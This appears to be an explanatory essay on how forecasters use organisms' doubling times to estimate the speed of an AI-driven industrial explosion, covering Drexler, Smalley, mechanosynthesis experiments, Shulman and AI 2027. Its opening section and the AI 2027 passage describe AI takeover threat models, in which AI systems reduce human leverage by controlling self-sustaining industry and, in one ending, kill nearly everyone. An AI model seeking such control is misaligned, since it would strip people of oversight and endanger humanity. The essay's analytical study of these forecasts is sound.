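# Biological Doubling Times in Forecasts of Industrial Explosion and AI Takeover

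## What a doubling time measures, and how organisms enter the forecasts

The doubling time of a growing stock is the time in which it becomes twice as large. Biologists measure it for bacteria, plants and animals, and economists can work it out for machines, factories or a whole economy. Since the 1980s a few writers on advanced technology have set the two kinds of number side by side. Living things copy themselves in hours or days, they argue, so robots and factories under the direction of artificial intelligence (AI) might eventually do the same. An organism's doubling time becomes a biological anchor when a forecaster takes it as the reference point for how fast machines could replicate. (The name also belongs to an unrelated method, which forecasts the arrival of advanced AI from the amount of computation in brains.)

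*The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It concludes that the amount of physical labour, by then supplied by robots and other machines, could ultimately double in days or weeks. A rich economy that grows at 2 or 3 per cent a year takes 23 to 35 years to double. The claim can only concern a peak rate, because a stock that doubled every week would be about 4.5 quadrillion times as large after a year, and energy, ore or room would run out long before then. Forethought took its figure from fruit flies and rats. Eric Drexler had argued from bacteria in 1986, and Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since drawn on insects, bacteria and algae.

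An industrial explosion is accelerating growth in physical production that begins once robots and factories can build more robots and factories without human labour. Today new factories need human workers, which industry can't manufacture. If robots replace them, industry can produce its own workforce, and growth speeds up if each generation of robots is also cheaper to make than the last. Forethought argues that the pace matters because a country ahead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military lead, and because new energy and computing capacity would further advance AI.

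In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. AI systems now depend on people to run the power stations and chip factories they need, which gives people leverage over them. An industry that could maintain and extend itself would reduce that leverage. Many routes to takeover involve new physical infrastructure under AI control, as Forethought notes, so faster physical growth would make a takeover possible sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats the industrial explosion as a stage of AI-driven growth and later discusses takeover separately, as one of the "grand challenges".

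### From payback time to doubling time

Forecasts of industrial growth often start from a payback time, the time a machine or sector needs to produce as much value as it cost to build. If a robot costs 100,000 dollars to make and does 100,000 dollars' worth of work a year, its payback time is one year. The doubling time is shorter because growth compounds. Robots finished in January are building more robots in February, long before the original robots have paid for themselves.

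Suppose a stock of machines $K$ has payback time $T$ and puts all its output into more machines. It then adds to itself at the rate $K/T$, so that

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \frac{K}{T}, \qquad K(t) = K_0\,e^{t/T}.$$

The stock's growth rate, as a fraction of its size per unit of time, is $1/T$. The stock doubles when $e^{t/T} = 2$, or at $t = T \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,T$. With a one-year payback, it doubles in about 0.69 years (8.3 months) and reaches 2.7 times its starting size after a full year.

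Every assumption in that calculation shortens the doubling time. If the owners reinvest half the output in machines and consume the rest, the same one-year payback gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. If half a year passes between paying for a machine and its first day of work, doubling takes almost exactly a year even with full reinvestment. Losing a tenth of the stock to wear each year has a smaller effect, raising the doubling time from 0.69 to 0.77 years. Present economies differ most from these assumptions in how little they reinvest. Forethought gives low reinvestment as one reason physical capital grows so slowly today, along with the need for human operators. Its estimates omit the factor of 0.69 and treat payback time and doubling time as equal, which matters little when the inputs are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

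Biologists calculate doubling times the same way. The ecologist Pianka, in *Population Growth and Regulation*, defines the intrinsic rate of increase, $r$, as births minus deaths per individual per unit of time, and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by $r$. *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens* gives a rate of 4.43 per hour for this salt-marsh bacterium, equivalent to a doubling time of 9.4 minutes.

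A cell has something like a payback time, which is the time a ribosome takes to make the protein for another ribosome. Ribosomes are the molecular machines that build proteins, and *The speed of life* (McCarty, 2025) reports that they string together about 20 amino acids a second. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (Mehta and Kondev, 2025) estimates that a ribosome's proteins contain some 7,400 links between amino acids, so making them takes one ribosome about six minutes. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* still takes about 20 minutes to double, because its ribosomes must also make the rest of the cell's protein. McCarty reports that the supply of ribosomes limits how fast it doubles.

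All of this assumes that the growing stock can make everything that goes into a new unit. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy supply that a replicating system can make. Forethought expects an array of factories, rather than single robots, to reach full closure. Each factory would produce parts for machines that produce parts for other machines, and together they could copy the whole array. Without full closure, growth depends on outside suppliers. Robot factories that made everything except their computer chips could expand quickly while spare chips lasted, but after that only as fast as the chip supply allowed.

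### How fast organisms double, and on what

The bacterium *V. natriegens* has the shortest doubling time on record, 9.8 minutes according to *Chasing bacterial chassis for metabolic engineering*, a review of microbes for industrial use. *Evidence for a bimodal distribution of Escherichia coli doubling times* (Irwin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) reports a threefold difference in doubling time for one strain of *E. coli* grown in two different liquids. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* (Yu, Liberton and colleagues, 2015) describes a cyanobacterium (a photosynthetic bacterium, often loosely called an alga) that doubles in under two hours. *Wolffia genome supplemental material* (2021) gives doubling times for two strains of *Wolffia*, a genus of duckweeds (tiny floating plants). The shortest doubling time recorded for the genus is about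 29 hours.

The animal figures are less direct because they come from birth and death schedules. For *Drosophila suzukii*, a fruit fly pest, *Development, Reproductive Output and Population Growth* (2014) reports a rate of increase of 0.179 per day. The common laboratory species, *Drosophila melanogaster*, reaches about 0.28 per day at 25 °C. The rat figure is the weakest of the set because Forethought took it from a school biology textbook.

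| Organism | Doubling time | Conditions and food | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* | 9.8 minutes | 37 °C, brain-heart broth with sea salt | *Chasing bacterial chassis for metabolic engineering* |
| *Escherichia coli* | 17–18 minutes | 37 °C, rich broth | Irwin and colleagues |
| *Escherichia coli* | 51–54 minutes | 37 °C, chemically defined medium | Irwin and colleagues |
| Cyanobacterium (*Synechococcus* UTEX 2973) | 1.9 hours | 41 °C, mineral medium, continuous light, 3% carbon dioxide | Yu and colleagues |
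| Duckweed (*Wolffia*) | 1.56–1.66 days | 25 °C, nutrient solution, continuous light | *Wolffia genome supplemental material* |
| Fruit fly (*D. melanogaster*) | about 2.5 days | 25 °C, cornmeal, molasses and yeast | Laboratory life table |
| Fruit fly (*D. suzukii*) | about 3.9 days | Life table | *Development, Reproductive Output and Population Growth* |
| Rat | about 6 weeks | "Good conditions" | Forethought |

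The bacteria in rich broth and the animals live on material that other organisms have already made. Flies get their protein from yeast, and *E. coli* in broth takes up finished amino acids. In the defined medium, the bacterium must build more of its own components from simple ingredients, and it takes three times as long to double. Mehta and Kondev estimate that a cell must form roughly ten times as many chemical bonds in minimal medium as in rich medium. The greater a replicator's closure, meaning the more it makes for itself, the longer a copy takes. The cyanobacterium comes closest to a self-sufficient industry, as it needs only light, water, carbon dioxide and mineral salts. Even so, the laboratory keeps it warm, lights it around the clock and supplies carbon dioxide at some seventy times the concentration in ordinary air.

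Even in a flask, organisms do not sustain their fastest growth rates. Yu and colleagues also weighed their cyanobacterium and found that its dry mass rose from 0.13 to 0.87 milligrams per millilitre in 16 hours, less than a sevenfold increase, or one doubling every 5.8 hours on average. If the culture had kept doubling at the headline rate of once every 1.9 hours, it would have grown more than 300-fold. Similarly, *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* reports that *V. natriegens* has doubled in under ten minutes mainly on complex media and for short periods.

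Bacterial growth slows much further outside the laboratory. Division is hard to observe directly in a gut, so *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild* (Gibson, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) estimated the rate from mutations. It divided the number of mutations a species accumulates per year in nature by the number it acquires per generation in the laboratory, which gives generations per year. By this estimate, *E. coli* divides once every 15 hours in the wild, some 45 times slower than its laboratory best. *Vibrio cholerae*, the cholera bacterium, slowed much less, from a doubling time of about 40 minutes to 1.1 hours. The method assumes that mutation rates per generation are the same in both settings, and the standard error on the *E. coli* figure is about half the estimate, but all five species that could be tested grew more slowly in the wild.

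Even the 15-hour figure overstates how fast the wild population grows, because it counts divisions but not deaths. In Pianka's terms, a population whose births and deaths balance has an $r$ of zero and never doubles, however fast its members divide. Every figure in the table describes a population with plentiful food and few deaths, conditions that wild populations have only for short periods.

### Existence proofs, bounds and priors

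A forecaster can put an organism's rate to three different uses, and they need different evidence.

An existence proof is a known case that shows something is possible, but not how to achieve it or how long achieving it would take. One record-holder is enough, even if it grew under ideal conditions. The cyanobacterium shows that a system running on light and simple chemicals can copy itself in two hours, so the shortest possible doubling time for such systems is two hours or less. The proof covers only the features the organism actually has. A fruit fly shows that something with a brain can double in a few days on a diet of yeast. But it has no metal parts and cannot make a computer chip or a steel beam, so it does not show whether a system that could make them would double as fast.

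Using the same rate as a bound means arguing that machines could go no faster, which reverses the inference. The record alone cannot establish this, because evolution may not have reached the fastest possible rate. Mehta and Kondev look to physics for a reason why nothing could beat the record. They imagine the fastest chemical replicator as a collection of molecules that each copy themselves, and divide the number of bonds in such a molecule by the highest rate at which chemistry can form them. The result depends enormously on the energy barrier that each reaction has to cross. The minimum doubling time is about 10 seconds for a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts, 480 seconds for 0.5, and some three thousand years for 1. The middle figure is close to the 600 seconds or so of *V. natriegens*. The calculation makes the observed record look reasonable without showing that it is the limit.

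The heat released during replication does not set a tighter limit on growth rates. The physicist Jeremy England calculated the minimum heat a dividing *E. coli* cell must release to satisfy the second law of thermodynamics, and found that the real cell releases at most about six times that amount. Trafton (2013), in *Physicist finds that E. coli replicate close to thermodynamic limits of efficiency*, reports his conclusion that bacteria could grow dramatically faster without violating the second law. England points out that bacteria have to do more than replicate, so evolution is unlikely to have maximized their growth rate. Forecasters have nonetheless used biological rates as a maximum speed as well as a minimum.

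The remaining use of organisms is to set a statistical prior, the probability a forecaster gives a claim before weighing the specific evidence. Priors often come from a set of comparable cases, called a reference class. Someone who knows only that a future industry will copy itself might ask how quickly self-copying things usually double. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* draws on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to argue that such estimates, known as outside views, can improve a forecast even though they ignore the particulars.

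A prior should reflect the whole range of cases, but the table above lists mostly the fastest growers. In a compilation of more than 200 bacterial species that Gibson and colleagues used, the median laboratory doubling time is 3 hours and the fastest is 10 minutes. Their median for the wild is 7 hours, with most species between 1 and 100 hours. The leprosy bacterium needs 300 to 600 hours even in the footpad of a mouse, and some bacteria in the deep-sea crust take years. It is also unclear whether the reference class should contain only organisms. According to Forethought, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled in number about every two years during their booms. The world's stock of robots took six years over its latest doubling. A forecaster who used these products as the comparison instead of bacteria would start from a doubling time of years rather than hours.

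## Drexler's assemblers and the copying time of bacteria

Eric Drexler was a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he published *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book describes assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects by bonding atoms one at a time or in small groups. An assembler system that could copy itself would be a replicator. Drexler expected replicators to make most goods from common materials without labour, but also warned that replicating assemblers and thinking machines posed "basic threats to people and to life on Earth". His argument is the oldest of those that reason from organisms to industry, so engineers have had forty years to act on it.

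### A thousand seconds per copy

Drexler calculated a replicator's copying time from its size and how fast it could work, not from bacteria. He then pointed out that bacteria take about as long.

His design starts with a robot arm a hundred atoms long, mounted on a box that holds its controls. Arm and box contain about a million atoms. More arms, a reader for the instruction tape, chemical processors and a small mechanical computer bring the total to less than 150 million. Drexler rounds this up to a billion to leave a margin for error. If the system places a million atoms a second, one copy takes

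$$\frac{10^9 \text{ atoms}}{10^6 \text{ atoms per second}} = 1{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 16.7 \text{ minutes}.$$

A half-built replicator does no work, so the doubling time equals the full copying time, not 0.69 times that, as it would with continuous reinvestment. Starting from one replicator, the number after $t$ seconds is $2^{t/1000}$. The table below compares Drexler's milestones with this formula. It assumes every atom is carbon, so a replicator has a mass of about $2 \times 10^{-17}$ kilograms.

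| Milestone | Doublings needed | Calculated time | Drexler's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.7 billion replicators | 36 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| One tonne | 65 | 18 hours | Less than a day |
| Mass of the Earth | 138 | 38 hours | Less than two days |
| Mass of the Sun and planets | 156 | 43 hours | "Another four hours" |

Drexler's figures are correct except for one small error. The Sun and planets together have about 333,000 times the Earth's mass, so reaching their mass takes 18 more doublings, or five hours rather than four (unless Drexler was counting from the end of the second day). He did not mean this as a forecast, and he adds that the chemicals would run out long before. The alarming result does not depend much on the replicators copying themselves as fast as bacteria. Replicators a hundred times slower would still reach the Earth's mass in a little over five months if their supplies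 lasted.

The assumed speed is the weakest input. Drexler defends a million atoms a second by pointing to carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that can process almost a million molecules a second. He also argues that an assembler arm, being some fifty million times shorter than a human arm, could swing that many times more often, so a million movements a second would be slow for it. But carbonic anhydrase converts small molecules and releases them into the surrounding water, rather than fixing them at chosen places in a structure.

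Ribosomes do build to a plan, but they are far slower than Drexler's arms. A ribosome adds 20 amino acids a second, with about 16 atoms in each, so it places roughly 300 atoms a second. At that rate, one arm would need about five weeks to place a billion atoms. A fast-growing bacterium doubles in under twenty minutes because it has tens of thousands of ribosomes working at once. Drexler's replicator would match that time with a few arms, each working thousands of times faster than a ribosome. The similar copying times therefore lend little support to the arm speed he assumed.

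### What cells prove and what Drexler adds

Drexler uses cells as an existence proof for the fairly narrow claim that molecular machines can make complex molecules under programmed control. Ribosomes read instructions from strands of RNA and build proteins to match, and cells also copy the ribosomes themselves. He argues that engineers could apply the same principle to better materials than protein. He writes that evolution had no easy way to change the cell's basic pattern, just as no breeder could turn a horse into a car, although engineers did build cars.

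Drexler adds a much wider range of products. In the book's main example, assemblers in a vat of fluid build a rocket engine in less than a day, using diamond fibres for strength and sapphire for heat resistance. The engine weighs over 90 per cent less than a metal one. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint the replicator calculation. They also stress Drexler's caveat that his machines "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

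No known organism builds rocket engines or diamond fibres, so this part of the argument has no existence proof. Later authors have chosen organisms more like the machines they imagine. Yudkowsky and Soares use algae to show that tiny solar-powered factories exist, and a proposal to grow robots from fly-sized organisms cites animals as a stronger proof than nanotechnology.

Drexler recognized the problem of closure. He observes that rabbits can replicate with less machinery because they get vitamins from their food, and that a replicator made of ordinary industrial parts would need either a supply of computer chips or a built-in chip factory. Molecular replicators would avoid this problem because their parts are atoms, which "come ready-made". But the replicator in his calculation floats in a bottle of chemicals that someone else has prepared.

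The computer scientist Nick Szabo doubts that a replicator can be both fast and self-sufficient. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, he points out that bacteria depend on a food web, while lichen, perhaps the simplest self-sufficient replicator, grows slowly. The cyanobacterium that doubles in 1.9 hours is a better example than lichen and weakens his point, though it is still about ten times slower than the record-holder. Szabo also suggests that so few diamond-like designs may be possible that none made of, say, ten million carbon atoms could copy itself in practice.

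Drexler also points out that large objects are harder to build quickly. A flat sheet of assembler arms, each placing a million atoms a second, would take about an hour to build a layer as thick as a sheet of paper and over a year to build a slab one metre thick. Faster arms could finish the slab in a day, but the waste heat from each square metre could cook hundreds of steaks and might destroy the machinery. He proposes making many small blocks in parallel, away from the building site, and having larger machines put them together. The thousand-second copying time therefore applies to something smaller than a bacterium, and a large factory would need a separate calculation.

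### Smalley's objection and the move to factories

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate and chemist at Rice University, thought assemblers were physically impossible. The summary of his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, gave "never" as the answer to how soon such robots would arrive. He argued that an assembler would need several fingers to control all the atoms involved in a reaction. Because those fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the reaction space and too sticky to release what they held.

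The two men then exchanged four letters, published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. An assembler would bring a whole reactive molecule to the right spot, much as an enzyme does, and the molecule's atoms would stay bonded to one another without being held.

Smalley focused on the comparison with enzymes. He wrote that assemblers using enzymes or ribosomes could do precise chemistry, but only in water, and that biology in water cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. Assemblers that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that no one had discovered. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices could do what water and random motion do in a cell. He said a machine would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until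 they were in the right position, and could carry out millions of steps a second. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make "a very, very short list".

Smalley was right that ribosomes are no evidence for chemistry in a vacuum, but wrong to take Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work. Drexler's case for dry chemistry relied on calculations in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). The US National Research Council reviewed such calculations in 2006, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *K. Eric Drexler*. The council concluded that no one could yet reliably predict the speed and error rates these systems would eventually reach, and Drexler's copying time depends on both.

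By the time of the letters, Drexler had moved away from free-living replicators. He now described nanofactories, in which fixed machines pass parts along conveyors and put small pieces together into larger ones. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". Its message, according to Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, was that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines. ("Grey goo" is the popular name for runaway replicators that consume everything around them.)

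This change made accidents less likely but kept exponential growth, because nanofactories could still build more nanofactories. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes Drexler's design for a desktop system with ten stages of assembly, which would make about a kilogram of product an hour. If the system weighed a kilogram and could make all its own parts, it would double in about an hour, less than four times the copying time of 1986. The reason for expecting such speed was by now entirely mechanical and no longer involved bacteria. Drexler argued in the letters that making moving parts a million times smaller lets them work a million times faster, and so raises a factory's output per kilogram by the same factor.

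### What researchers have built since 1986

No one has built an assembler, so no one has measured how long one takes to copy itself. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the machine as "proposed", and Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, calls it a long-term goal. But researchers have begun to do the chemistry that Smalley and Drexler argued about.

The most direct work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes the company's method, which reverses the arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope. The microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and forms an image from the tiny current between them. The inverted version moves a broad,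 flat silicon chip over tall molecules standing on a surface. Each molecule images the chip and can also serve as a tool for changing it.

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes using these tools to place pairs of carbon atoms on a silicon chip. The researchers first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive site, then stripped a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule to expose its carbon pair. With the voltage at zero, they brought the chip and molecule together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each step. Once the carbon had bonded to the silicon, they pulled the two apart, which broke the carbon's bond with the tool and left the pair on the chip.

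This worked in 184 of 197 attempts at single pairs, a yield of 93 per cent. For more complicated structures, the yield ranged from 84 to 97 per cent, and the largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms. The team also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms that no one had reported before. They did all of this at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion paper by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), shows how much the result depends on the tool. On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then made a new tool with shorter legs and with carbon in place of a single germanium atom. It removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 attempts at 77 degrees. They used it to cut a pattern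 about ten atoms in size, and once corrected a mistake by removing a stray atom.

These experiments count against the broad form of Smalley's objection, because mechanical positioning can produce the intended reaction with high reliability, without water or enzymes. His narrower point about a short list of reactions still stands, since the company has shown only a few, with carbon, silicon and hydrogen. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 article in a cryonics newsletter, points out that Drexler never denied that a factory would also need many other reactions, automation and error correction.

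Current techniques are still very far from producing a replicator. Drexler's arm and its box alone would contain about 55,000 times as many atoms as the largest carbon pattern. At a yield of 97 per cent, only about one run in twenty would complete 100 placements without an error. A microscope placing one pair of atoms a minute would need about 950 years to place a billion atoms. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) expects today's large instruments to lead to microscopic assemblers, then to nanoscale ones, and eventually to huge numbers of them working in parallel. The work would resemble what Drexler described only at that last stage.

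Drexler's letters also recommended using molecules that assemble themselves in solution. Chemists can now fold DNA into programmed shapes, some with moving parts. But Dam (2026) reports in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* that their use is still limited because they have poor stability and are difficult to manufacture at large scale.

### What forty years can say about faster research

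In his first letter, Drexler reminded Smalley of having said that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong. Both parts of the remark fit the record so far. Cells had already shown that programmable molecular machines could exist when Drexler began writing, yet forty years later the first dry, positioned reactions are only just becoming reliable. An organism's copying time is no guide to this delay, because it measures only how fast a finished design copies itself and excludes the time needed to invent it.

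The delay partly reflects how little effort went into the problem. Drexler complained in 2003 that the belief that molecular manufacturing was infeasible had held back American work on it, and he argued that uncoordinated science projects could never achieve it. The delay does not show that assemblers are impossible, or that a finished one would be slow, though it would be stronger evidence against them if a well-funded programme had spent those forty years trying to build one.

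Far more capable AI could change the pace of research, and Drexler expected some AI systems to serve as "powerful engines of design". AI has already overcome one obstacle described in his book. In 1986 the best computer programs could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, but researchers now use AI to predict and design proteins, as Ventura notes. AI is also used in microscopy. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports on a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can manipulate individual molecules.

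Dividing the forty years by an assumed AI speed-up would not show how long an assembler would take to develop. A hundredfold speed-up would reduce them to about five months, but experimenters would still have to make new tool molecules, cool their instruments and wait for images. AI could shorten those steps only by improving the equipment or running many more microscopes at once. The calculation also leaves out the work still to be done, and since no one has finished an assembler, forecasters cannot infer from the past forty years how much work remains.

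## Shulman and AI 2027: from factory payback times to insects and bacteria

Drexler's forecast depended on a machine that no one has yet built. Carl Shulman in 2023 and Daniel Kokotajlo's team in 2025 instead started from car factories and estimated how quickly AI could turn them into a self-reproducing industry. Their estimated doubling times ranged from a few months to a year. Both then cited insects and microbes to argue that growth could eventually become far faster.

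### A billion robots a year

Shulman is an independent researcher who has advised the funder Open Philanthropy on AI. He gave his estimates in a June 2023 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He assumed that AI could already do the thinking that industry needs, from research to factory management, and concluded that manual labor would then be the scarcest input. At the time, the world made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and the better ones cost about $50,000 each.

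Car makers built more than 60 million cars a year and took in over two trillion dollars. Shulman proposed converting their factories to make robots, much as the United States converted civilian industry in the Second World War. He said that if the factories produced the same mass of robots as they now do of cars, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year. The arithmetic holds up, since 60 million cars at 1.5 tonnes each weigh 90 million tonnes, which allows 90 kilograms for each robot.

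The car industry's revenue is harder to reconcile with a billion robots, because it comes to only 2,000 dollars per robot, and Shulman put the price of a good industrial robot at 50,000. He accepted that cars are worth somewhat less per kilogram than high-end robots, but he expected AI to save most of the wage bill, since wages pay mainly for skill and judgement. He thought a robot might eventually cost 5,000 dollars, but a billion robots at that price would still cost 5 trillion, two and a half times the car industry's revenue.

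People would have to build the first robots. Shulman suggested that AI could direct untrained workers through smartphones worn on headsets, telling them exactly how to move. He estimated that physical movement makes up about a tenth of present work, so a rich country could multiply its manual labour tenfold by moving people out of offices. Once robots approached the human population in number and worked around the clock, human manual labour would no longer matter much.

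### From payback to replication

Shulman first estimated speed by financial payback time. A robot that costs 50,000 dollars and does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year pays for itself within months. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a June 2024 interview, he noted that a 30,000-dollar AI chip doing the work of a professional paid 100 dollars an hour would pay for itself even faster, in 300 hours, or less than two weeks.

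Those payback times use today's wages, which Shulman noted would collapse once robots and chips were plentiful, so he turned to what a robot costs to make. A company today might spread the cost of a factory over ten years. An industry that doubles every year has to build a whole new factory for each year's output, so he multiplied capital costs by ten. He also estimated that better designs, larger scale and the removal of human labour would cut costs by a factor of ten or more. The two effects roughly cancel, so he estimated that the robot population would double in less than a year at first and later in months.

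The increase follows from the accounting, but the saving is a judgement about technology that does not yet exist, and the result is sensitive to that judgement. If both factors are ten, and a robot does 200,000 dollars' worth of work a year and costs 50,000 dollars, all of it capital, it pays for itself in three months. If the saving were only threefold, it would take ten months.

Shulman made similar calculations for chips and electricity in 2024. TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had revenue of about 70 billion dollars in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about 100 billion. To pay for all of that out of a single year's sales, on top of its other costs, it would need to charge around 2.4 times as much. Shulman argued that buyers could afford the higher price because chips are cheap compared with the skilled labour they would replace.

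For solar panels, Shulman used the energy payback time, which is how long a panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. Studies estimate this at around two-thirds of a year for the best combinations of panel and location. Rapid expansion would lengthen it, because building new panel factories also takes energy. But Shulman expected roughly another tenfold improvement, which would bring the doubling time to about a month. He noted that the price of solar panels had fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1, and that biological examples show that further progress is physically possible.

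Organisms are important evidence for that estimate. A cyanobacterium captures enough light to build a copy of itself within hours, so a solar collector can capture the energy used to make it far faster than any panel does. But a cyanobacterium produces no electricity, and the fall in panel prices is weak evidence that panels take less energy to make, since prices can fall for other reasons.

### Organisms as a higher ceiling

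Shulman had already arrived at a doubling time of months when he first mentioned organisms in the 2023 interview. He said technology could go faster than that, because "biology is able to reproduce at faster rates". Some bacteria divide every 20 to 60 minutes, he said, fast cyanobacteria double in a day, and fruit flies have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks. In 2024 he gave 12 hours for cyanobacteria, a couple of days for duckweed, and a hundredfold increase in a matter of weeks for fruit flies. These numbers are cautious, since the fastest cyanobacterium measured in a laboratory doubles in 1.9 hours, and fruit flies at their fastest would increase a hundredfold in about 17 days.

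He also gave several reasons not to apply the numbers directly to industry. The fastest-growing bacteria feed on material from elsewhere, and the equipment to supply them with energy and ideal conditions would take time to build. Flies interested him because they have brains, which shows that a system that includes some computing can double within days. But a brain wires itself partly at random as it grows, and no one can load a trained AI into it the way they can onto a chip. A fly's doubling time is therefore weak evidence of how fast an industry could make computers to run AI.

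Rob Wiblin, who hosted the 2024 interview, asked whether a lily pad was a good analogy for an economy of silicon and metal. Shulman answered by citing the prices of chips and robots and the energy payback of solar panels. He returned to organisms when Wiblin suggested that the picture might be too strange to be likely. Shulman replied that it would be surprising if growth could go no faster than today, given that biology shows the "ceilings of performance are much higher" for replication as well as for computing.

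Shulman's biological comparison shows that present growth rates are not close to a physical limit, but it does not show that machines of steel and silicon could approach the rates of insects. 80,000 Hours went further than Shulman in its introduction to the episode, suggesting that a few months might be a conservative estimate for the machine economy's doubling time because some complex organisms copy themselves in days. That inference holds only if organisms and machines have to do similar work to make each copy.

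### Wiblin's objection about size and complexity

Wiblin raised this problem in the same interview. He said that cyanobacteria double in under a day, small plants in a couple of days, insects in perhaps a week and mice in perhaps a couple of months. Human populations grow by at most about 4 per cent a year, doubling every 17 years. Larger and more complicated organisms take longer, and an economy that makes computer chips from many different materials is very complicated. He suggested that such an economy might take years rather than months to double.

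Shulman agreed that the trend was real. He attributed much of it to food, since a wild animal uses most of the energy it gets from food to find more. When farmers supply the food, large animals can grow very fast. Breeders have produced chickens that are far bigger at six weeks than a wild adult. Humans also need years of learning before they can do an adult's work, whereas a company can train an AI once and copy it to every new machine.

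The point about learning is strong, because any robot that runs on copied software skips the learning that mainly explains why people take so much longer than mice. The chicken example is less convincing. A six-week-old broiler has grown quickly but has not reproduced, and it has eaten grain that took a farm months to grow. For an industry that supplies itself, the farm must count as part of the system, and the whole system doubles much more slowly than the bird gains weight.

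Neither point addresses Wiblin's reason for expecting an industry to grow slowly, which was the variety of materials involved. An industry has to expand its mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations together, whereas a chicken only has to turn one kind of feed into one kind of body.

### AI 2027's steps from car factories to algae

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops AI far more capable than any human. In the "race" ending, AI systems take over and kill nearly everyone, while in the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain pauses to make its AI trustworthy. Robots multiply in both endings. The scenario links to Shulman's interview where it describes AI instructing human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

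In a separate passage, the team explains how fast a robot economy might grow, starting with present economies and moving to a car factory, then plants and insects, and finally bacteria and algae. At two steps, the team writes that the previous figure could be an underestimate. The table converts each doubling time into a growth rate relative to today's economy.

| Reference point | Doubling time | Growth rate relative to today |
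|---|---|---|
| Present human economy | About 20 years | 1 |
| Fast-developing countries such as China | Sometimes under 10 years | Over 2 |
| Car factory, by weight of output | Under a year | Over 20 |
| Robot economy depicted in the scenario | About a year, or less with trade | About 20 to 30 |
| Plants and insects | "Sometimes just weeks" | About 350, taking three weeks |
| Engineered ocean algae | Half a day | About 14,600 |

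The car factory is Tesla's in Shanghai. Kokotajlo's team did not know its weight, so they estimated it from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons. Scaling by floor area gives about 590,000 tons for the factory. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in roughly five months. The team rounded this to less than a year and suggested that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself as fast.

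An assembly plant is far from self-sufficient, because it buys its steel, batteries and chips. If the factories, mines and power stations behind those supplies weighed four times as much as the plant, the system would need two years to produce its own weight. The team expected the early robot economy to avoid this problem by buying supplies from the human economy. It therefore estimated a doubling time of about a year for a fully autonomous robot economy, and a shorter time while the robot economy could trade with the human one.

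The team compared the robot economy to plants and insects only tentatively, with a "perhaps". If robots eventually became intricate enough, the robot economy might double in a few weeks, provided that it had the raw materials. The team then argued that even this might be too slow, because organisms work under constraints that engineers could avoid. A plant has to carry everything it needs to reproduce inside one body, whereas an economy can divide the work among specialised factories and ship parts between them. Wiblin, by contrast, treats the many parts of an economy as a reason for slow growth. Specialised machines make each part faster than a general-purpose machine would, but they also need transport and storage, and every kind of machine has to multiply at about the same rate. The passage does not estimate how these effects balance out.

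The team also cited only fast-growing organisms. Elephants and oak trees would have given no reason to treat a year as an underestimate.

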